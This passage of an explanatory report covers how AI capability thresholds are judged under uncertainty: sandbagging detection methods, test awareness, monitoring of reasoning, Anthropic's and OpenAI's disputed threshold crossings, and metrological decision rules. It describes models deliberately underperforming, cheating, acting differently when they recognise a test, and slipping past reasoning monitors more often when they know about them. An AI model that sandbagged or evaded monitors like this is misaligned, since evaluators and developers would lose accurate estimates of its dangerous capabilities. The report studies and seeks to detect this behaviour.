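In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance, and the team changed its mind about Cedar. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on those exercises after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. The rise from training was therefore a poor guide to how much Oak had been holding back.

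Training also improved the honest models. Baobab, one of these, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always made the same moves, so they only had to copy one successful game. Training on a task other than the tested one revealed Cedar's sandbagging but not Oak's. Training the two models not to refuse didn't recover any of the performance they were hiding.

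Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train on examples from the test itself. For a threshold this is often good enough. If training raises the invented model from 46% to 56%, the model has crossed, and it doesn't matter for the verdict whether it had been sandbagging or had only needed a better example. (The exception is training that teaches a new trick, as in the tic-tac-toe games.)

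Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. In a trial game with five simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. The final game may also have made sandbagging harder to detect in one way, and easier in another, than it would be in practice. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they never needed to reason about it in text that someone might read. But password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

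### Adding noise to a model's weights

Tice and colleagues look for sandbagging by adding random numbers to a model's weights, the parameters set during training, and running the test again. This damage should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it disrupts the skill, so that the score rises before it falls.

They increase the noise in about 100 small steps, repeat this with five random draws, and calculate an improvement ratio:

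$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any level of noise. Since m is the best of about 500 results, an honest model will often come out slightly above 1 by luck.

| Model and test | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
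| DeepSeek 7B (password-locked), school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large (with the developer's note), school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models outside its training data. But the ratios for honest and sandbagging models can be close. Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 1.14 on mathematics when it was honest and 1.18 on hazardous knowledge when it was sandbagging.

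The method did much worse on Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. Applying those ratios to the invented score of 46% gives 50.3% and 47.7%, a difference of little more than one task in 50. Most of Tice and colleagues' models were following an instruction to underperform, and noise apparently disrupts that behavior more easily than a trained imitation.

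Mahran's October 2026 paper offers an explanation of the noise results, though it reports no new experiments. It treats the ability to tell inputs apart as a requirement for any skill. A model that can't distinguish two questions with different answers must get at least one wrong, but a model that can distinguish them could still answer as if it couldn't. Mahran proves that a model which draws every distinction a weaker model draws could in principle copy the weaker model's answers exactly, and that no test of its answers could then distinguish the two models. More careful judges help only when the copy is imperfect. The proof shows that such a copy exists, but it doesn't show that any real model could work out how to produce it.

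This result does not apply to adding noise, because noise changes the model. Mahran assumes that sandbagging depends on a small part of the input or weights, while the skill is spread over most of them, so noise breaks the sandbagging first. If that is right, the rise in scores should shrink on tasks that need more steps of processing, because noise would break those skills early as well. Nobody has tested this prediction, but Tice and colleagues raised a similar concern about harder tests such as software engineering, the kind of test that thresholds for hacking and AI research depend on.

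### Looking for sandbagging in the scores

Testers who can't alter a model can judge it only by its answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and has only about a 2% chance of getting 16 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

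Phi-3-medium would have failed this check, because a ratio above 10 is possible only if it scored below 10% while sandbagging. But the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* did not score below chance when told to underperform. One of them, Llama-3-8B, mostly chose answers by their position in the list instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines this pattern as a possible warning sign, but cautions that a sophisticated model could also imitate an honest spread of answers.

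Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a formal test that starts by assuming the agent is sandbagging. They simulate an agent that faces 50 tasks and gets a danger score from 0 to 90 on each. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators withdraw it. Otherwise it is released and can act freely for a further period. An agent that wants high scores then does best by holding back during the evaluation. To decide whether a series of scores $r_1, r_2, \dots$ came from such an agent or from a weak one, they calculate

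$$\Lambda = \prod_t \frac{p_{\text{weak}}(r_t)}{p_{\text{sandbag}}(r_t)}$$

and reject sandbagging only if Λ is large enough. In their simulation, a weak agent scores 0 on 95% of tasks, while the most dangerous action scores 0 only 1% of the time. If a sandbagging agent would have taken the most dangerous action at some point, a score of 0 there multiplies Λ by 95. If it would have played safe, it behaves just like the weak agent, and the score adds no information.

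This is why the test works better with lenient limits. It separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points, but it was nearly useless with a limit of 100 points and a further period of 100 steps, because a sandbagging agent then had to play safe almost from the start.

The test also requires the agent to know the limit and the length of the further period, and to respond to them optimally. Testers must know how likely each score is under each action and how an honestly weak agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the limit is, which would be difficult with thresholds that companies publish. They didn't try the test on language models.

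### How often models recognize a test

A model would have more opportunity to sandbag if it could tell when it was being tested. Test awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it may be under evaluation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.

In later figures, the rate depends heavily on what testers count. According to IAPS, AISI's testing for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card found that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The disclosure rate alone would have suggested that awareness was falling. The 80% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%.

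Apollo Research (2026) argues that test awareness undermines evaluations as evidence. But for awareness to lower a capability score, a model must also have a reason to do badly and be able to do so. The models that meant to fail but wrote correct code did not manage it. Recognizing a test could equally lead a model to try harder.

Experiments on safety behavior show similarly mixed effects. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results. Telling it the correct objective and telling it a wrong one shifted the results in opposite directions.

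A newer model did behave differently when told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Since cheating can inflate a score, this kind of awareness might even make a capability test more accurate.

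### What METR learned from GPT-5's reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning gives testers more direct evidence of what it is trying to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review found many cases of cheating, so GPT-5 evidently wrote down some things its developer would not have liked. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

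The argument assumes that a model must reason in writing to sandbag. METR had found in separate experiments that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect this from the writing. Choosing which long software tasks to fail, and failing them plausibly, would probably require such reasoning, but a habit trained into a model, like Cedar's, would not require it.

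Reviews also miss some sandbagging even when the model's reasoning is available. Mahran summarizes an experiment in which models told to sandbag wrote out their reasoning for a monitor to check. The monitor approved 2–6% of successful attempts when the models didn't know about the monitor and 16–36% when they did. Outsiders can't fully repeat METR's check because the published GPT-5 report leaves out some of the longer extracts of reasoning. Sato said on LessWrong that none of METR's redactions affected its conclusions.

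### A doubt that more tasks cannot remove

Suppose the developer of the invented model runs 1,200 tasks instead of 50 and again gets 46%. The 95% interval is now 43% to 49%, just below the 50% threshold. But if the model could be holding back by as much as 10 points, its true success rate could be as high as 59%. Running a million tasks would make the interval very narrow but wouldn't reduce the 10-point uncertainty, because a model that consistently underperforms would do so on the new tasks too.

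Like weak elicitation, the possibility that a model held back casts doubt only on a score below the threshold. If the model had scored 56% on the 1,200 tasks, the conclusion that it had crossed the threshold would still hold.

Testers can meet a policy that requires 95% confidence to rule out a crossing only if they think there is at most a 5% chance that the model is hiding enough ability to cross the threshold. If they think the chance is 10%, they can't be more than 90% confident that it hasn't crossed, no matter how many tasks it fails. For other evidence, they could train the model on correct examples, compare its answers with and without a label calling the test a dangerous-capability evaluation, as in *Propensities Please* (2026), or check its behavior against system logs that it can't write to.

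A review of the model's reasoning could help as well. Suppose it never accuses an honest model and misses 36% of sandbagging ones, the worst rate in the monitoring experiment. If it finds nothing, the chance of sandbagging falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.36}{0.10 \times 0.36 + 0.90} \approx 3.8\%$$

That leaves only about 1.2 percentage points for all other sources of error. The starting figure of 10% is invented. The few known cases of uninstructed sandbagging all come from tests with a planted incentive, so they can't be used to derive a better figure.

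## Disputed crossings at AI companies, 2025 and 2026

A developer that cannot rule out a crossing still has to decide how to treat the model. Anthropic faced that decision with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model crosses the threshold in question if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. Models that crossed it needed protections called ASL-3, which include stronger security against theft and filters that block dangerous requests.

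According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had since October 2024 required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If Anthropic could no longer make that case, the safeguards applied, so it did not have to show that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, gives the results:

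| Help available | Score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set its line for ASL-3 at a multiple of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70%. That score is inside the margin for Opus 4 and well outside it for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's verdicts fit this pattern, since it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for ASL-3 with Opus 4 but felt able to rule it out for Sonnet 4.

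Opus 4 scored below the cutoff in this trial, and everyone who used it made critical errors in their plans. Based on this trial alone, the better guess may be that the model had not crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards because that guess wasn't safe enough to rely on.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Both times OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition and was acting as a precaution. The "High" label on GPT-5.3-Codex therefore means only that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's later notice about Astra applied the same reasoning to the Critical level.

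### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic used its thresholds to decide when to switch on its own safeguards. It had also hoped that if a model reached one, it could show the evidence to other developers and governments and persuade them to act too. In February 2026, when it announced a complete rewrite of the policy, Anthropic admitted that this had mostly failed. It had found the preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

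Anthropic gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Claude models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results were not convincing evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but its results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, developers have stronger models than the ones it tested.

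Treating unclear cases as crossings settled the company's own duties, but it did little to persuade anyone else, because "we are not sure" is a weak argument for asking a competitor to spend money. This precaution would also become more demanding. Anthropic says it could manage the ASL-3 safeguards, but the protections it had in mind for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". A company will find it much harder to treat a doubtful case as a crossing if doing so requires a pause rather than a set of filters.

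#### What replaced the old levels

The new policy still has a table of capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer automatically triggers a fixed list of controls. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are mostly that a developer make "a strong argument" that some kind of catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It reports on its progress toward safety goals it has made public, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger from all its models together.

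A risk assessment suits the evidence better than a pass mark did, because it can include reasons for doubt, but its conclusion is harder to check. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot say in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

A crossing still has some fixed consequences. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the company's Risk Report leaves out information that safety researchers would need to judge the risk, it must have the report reviewed by outsiders who see nearly everything. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until the company can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

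Anthropic kept rewording its thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) applied the higher biology threshold to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams build weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May the company changed this to models that can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and lowered the required damage to comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that greatly helps an expert team without replacing the specialists might therefore have crossed the April threshold but not the May one. A model that can replace them, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, might cross the May threshold but not the April one.

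### Four versions of the research threshold

The threshold for automating AI research has changed more often than any other, and the main dispute of 2026 is about this one.

| Date of policy | When a model or company crosses |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: models can fully automate entry-level AI research work, or can dramatically speed up the growth of effective computing power |
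| February 2026 | Models can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, with two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year as the measure of acceleration |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or capabilities improve at twice the rate expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation |
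| July 2026 | As in April, but the rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help |

Anthropic uses "twice the rate" to mean two years of progress in one. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice that rate would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

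The July change settles a case that the April wording had left open. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, so that progress without AI tools would fall to half its old rate, and AI help restores the old rate. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April wording. But it is no faster than in the past, so it doesn't cross the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, where faster progress leads to still faster progress, and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also tightened a second condition. In April it was enough that continuing the trend "could" bring more acceleration, but now this must be "likely".

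The explanation makes sense, but both changes made the threshold harder to cross, and a month later Anthropic's unpublished estimate was just below it.

### February 2026: sixteen members of staff

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the research threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The tests behind this conclusion were becoming less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. It scored 0.613 on a second suite, where Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer had chosen that cutoff by judgment. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 problems.

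The remaining evidence was a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Staff said the model could not manage a vague task for a week on its own and lacked the knowledge of the organization needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

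METR reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished Anthropic material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little information about the risk because of its small sample, framing, and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

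The answer options can hide uncertainty. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could become a drop-in replacement, they would all have answered "no", and the published result would have been the same as if they had all thought it impossible. The sample is also small. Even if 15 people who answered "no" were a random selection of Anthropic's technical staff, up to about 18% of the staff could hold the opposite view, by the same calculation as for a model that fails every task.

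METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, and it would stand even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic had based its argument on Opus 4.6 being unable to fully automate research. But the policy also counts dramatic acceleration as a crossing, and AI could speed up research a great deal before it can do all of it. On acceleration, Anthropic offered only some early-stage charts. Its best estimate from them, held with low confidence, was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

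METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report, but it had run its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. The conclusion was therefore probably right, even though the published reasons for it were poor.

### August 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

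Six months later, acceleration had become the main issue. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes it, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products, and AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, though not yet doubling its speed.

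Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which it shared with outside evaluators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By Brinsa's account, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

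In Anthropic's example of a year with a ninefold gain, a rate of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76-fold, while the threshold requires 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell these apart. So although "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, it was misleading about what the company knew.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. But the second finding undercuts Anthropic's August conclusion that it had not crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had concluded that it had, outside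 review would have become compulsory for a heavily redacted report.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reports that on 10 November it filed the amendment that declared the threshold met because of expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In the 9 November system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says that it does not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

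### Where people disagree about the data

METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal figures, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, but they did not try those models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

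The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores since October 2025 had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

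Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Another doubt is whether the acceleration is lasting, because a single jump from one unusually good model would also make the fitted line steeper. METR thinks newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong. The redrawn chart shows that a jump at the first Mythos model also fits the scores quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still an acceleration but some way short of a doubling.

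| How someone estimates the change | Rate compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A jump, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 |

The scores would have to be very precise to show whether Anthropic's increase is above or below a factor of 2. On dprkay's reading of the chart, the index is now rising by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and exactly double would be between 30 and 31, only about one and a half points above the current rate. The scores of two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same underlying model differ by slightly more than that.

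Results from later models will show whether the steeper trend lasts, but not whether it extends beyond tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from such tasks.

### Where people disagree about what the threshold means

Even if everyone accepted that the index is rising exactly 1.9 times as fast as before, and that small errors don't matter, it would still be unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. This is because the policy compares current progress with two different things.

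One is the fastest sustained rate from the time before AI contributed much. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, doesn't quite match that. METR says the period includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. But AI tools may already have been helping during part of it, which would make the increase look smaller.

The policy's second comparison is with the rate that Anthropic would expect *now* without significant AI help. This can give quite a different answer. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and the contributions simply add up, other causes supply a fifth of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would then be running at 1.18 times the old rate, and the ratio that matters is

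$$\frac{1.9}{1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 1.6$$

Progress would have to run at about 2.7 times the old rate to reach 2 on this comparison. This is only an illustration, because the 80% is a rough guess and the real causes probably interact. But it means that Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before while research is still less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. The first claim is close to what METR found in November, and the second is close to what Anthropic wrote in August.

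Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In her summary of the policy, she mentions the historical comparison and treats a doubling as sufficient if it is plausibly due to AI. On that reading, 1.9 is close enough to a doubling, given the width of the interval, and METR's 80% makes AI a plausible cause. Someone who insists on the second comparison can accept all of METR's figures and still conclude that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

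The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic observes or *expects*. This allowed the company to declare the threshold met on 10 November without claiming that any existing model had met it. The crossing therefore depends on the company's forecasts, which outsiders can't inspect. The wording doesn't specify whose progress has to double. If it means the whole industry's, METR's figures for Anthropic don't settle whether the threshold was met.

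The three claims also cover different periods. METR's "plausible" is about models from mid-July, Cotra's argument is based on progress up to October, and Anthropic's declaration is about the future. Because progress is speeding up, all three could be right.

### What staff estimates can show

Anthropic's employees think AI is helping them far more than these figures suggest. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's messaging system, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

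A factor of 12 for researchers need not conflict with a factor of 2 for capabilities, as Cotra explains. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and computing power is the other. In Anthropic's ninefold example each supplies half. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, an 81-fold gain needs algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three times their old rate. Researchers' work is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because they also need computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much work. For a given speed-up *u* in the researchers' own work, the whole company's progress then speeds up by

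$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{u}}{2}$$

Cotra estimates that a doubling requires a speed-up of 4 to 9 times, depending on the assumptions. She raises this to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but thinks the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Applied to three estimates from Anthropic, the formula gives:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of staff | Implied speed-up of progress |
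|---|---|---|
| February survey, median | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Figure Anthropic reported for Mythos | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| October polls, average | 12 times | 2.2 times |

The last row agrees surprisingly well with METR's benchmark estimate. But the formula works only if *u* is the speedup of everything a researcher does, including thinking and meetings, and people answering a poll probably don't mean this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true 4x would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI tools if every technical employee could work four hours in each hour. Its author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

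Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in May, the median estimates were that AI made respondents 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that even the lower figures may be too high. Under the formula, an input of 3 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.4, while an input of 1.4 speeds it up by a factor of less than 1.1. A single round of answers can't show whether a company is past a factor of 2, but a company could still track change by asking the same people the same question every few months.

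### Redactions

Before METR could publish, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

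This reason has some merit, because if AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods that speed it up would make matters worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason, and a reader cannot tell which motive is behind it. METR did not endorse the reason, and noted that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR could at least say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

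Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes the reasoning Anthropic published in its August report. He says the company several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the report and had not used it.

The redactions affect the threshold's two requirements unequally. METR could publish its estimate of the acceleration, and outsiders such as dprkay could redraw the chart and argue about the slope. But the policy also requires that automation be a plausible cause, and Cotra says Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration.

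## Rules for deciding when the evidence is uncertain

An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 poses a problem that laboratories also face when they test goods against legal limits. Suppose the law allows 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, and a sample measures 9.8 on an instrument that could easily be off by 0.5. The laboratory needs a decision rule, which sets out in advance how to decide whether a sample passes when the measurement is uncertain. The standard guide to such rules is JCGM 106, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

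The guide applies only to a property with essentially one true value. The invented threshold of 50% didn't qualify as first stated, because it didn't specify the number of attempts or the tools. From here on, suppose the policy specifies one attempt per task, a named scaffold and a token budget. The model passed 23 of its 50 tasks, or 46%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

OIML turns a reading into a probability that the item meets the requirement. This takes a prior, which is a statement of how likely each true value seemed before the test. A flat prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 23 passes and 27 failures, the chance that the true rate p is at least 50% is

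$$\frac{\int_{0.5}^{1} p^{23}(1-p)^{27}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1} p^{23}(1-p)^{27}\,dp} \approx 0.29$$

So there is about a 29% chance that the model has crossed.

### Simple acceptance and guard bands

The easiest decision rule, simple acceptance, compares the reading with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. Under this rule, the model has not crossed the 50% limit because its reading is 46%. People already argue this way about AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organization that accepts a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 because its limit is 0.25.

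OIML also calls the rule "shared risk" because both sides agree to accept some mistakes. When a reading is very close to the limit, the verdict can be wrong almost half the time.

Simple acceptance works well when the measurement is precise. In one legal procedure for checking instruments, twice the standard error must be no more than a third of the largest error the law permits. A capability policy could similarly reject any test whose doubled standard error exceeds 3 percentage points. Near a 50% threshold, a test would need about 1,100 tasks to meet that limit. With 50 tasks, the doubled standard error is 14 points.

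A guard band is a safety margin between the legal limit and the reading at which an item passes or fails. Its direction depends on which mistake the rule-maker most wants to avoid. French speed cameras use a guard band that favors the driver. Most cameras deduct 5 km/h from speeds below 100 km/h and 5% from speeds above that, according to *Traffic enforcement cameras in France*, a page from ANTAI, the agency that processes automated fines. A driver recorded at 97 km/h therefore counts as doing 92. The deduction equals the error inspectors tolerate when they check the device, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The authorities, quoted in The Connexion's *Driving in France*, want proof that the driver was speeding "in 100% of cases".

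OIML works through a similar case in which police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. If the radar's standard error is 2% of the reading, they should issue a ticket only from

$$\frac{100}{1 - 0.02 \times 3.09} \approx 107 \text{ km/h}$$

By the same standard, the invented model would have to pass 36 of 50 tasks before anyone declared a crossing.

Manufacturers often put the guard band on the other side, to protect the buyer. In another of OIML's examples, a factory makes resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500, and its inspectors accept only those that measure within 0.18. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification, and the inspectors reject 7 of them. They accept one of the 10 that don't meet it. OIML calls the chance of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. Moving the pass mark lowers one risk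 but raises the other, and only better measurement lowers both. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), better measurement of AI should likewise reduce the need for large safety margins.

### A three-way verdict

A rule can also have a guard band on each side of the threshold, with a third verdict, "undetermined", for results that fall within the bands. For one-sided 95% confidence, each band is 1.645 standard errors wide, or about 11.6 points with 50 tasks. A model is then judged not to have crossed the threshold if it passes 19 tasks or fewer, and to have crossed it if it passes 31 or more. Results from 20 to 30 are undetermined, including the model's 23.

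The exact test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use would clear the model only if it had 18 passes or fewer. With 19 passes, a flat prior gives a 4.6% chance that the model crossed the threshold, but a model exactly at the threshold would get 19 or fewer passes 5.9% of the time. Neither method is wrong, so a policy has to specify which one to use.

With only 50 tasks, the middle zone is so wide that a model with a true success rate of 40%, ten points below the threshold, would score inside it more than half the time. With 1,200 tasks, the zone shrinks to scores between about 47.6% and 52.4%, so a model that scores 46% is judged to be below the threshold.

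*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) illustrates a rule that allows a system if the whole confidence interval for its score clears the threshold, and escalates the case if the threshold falls inside the interval. Escalation should lead to a specific next step. In OIML's example of a banned growth hormone in farm animals, the legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above. A suspect sample then goes through a separate confirmation procedure.

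For an AI model, the follow-up could be more tasks or a different kind of test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how much a test can add when it separates models past the threshold from others well. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team exercise succeeds 90% of the time against models past the threshold and 10% of the time against others. One failed exercise would divide the odds of a crossing by nine, lowering the invented model's probability from 29% to about 4%. If the developer runs more tasks instead, it should judge the old and new results together, because letting a second test replace the first would give the model another chance to pass by luck.

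### The cost rule

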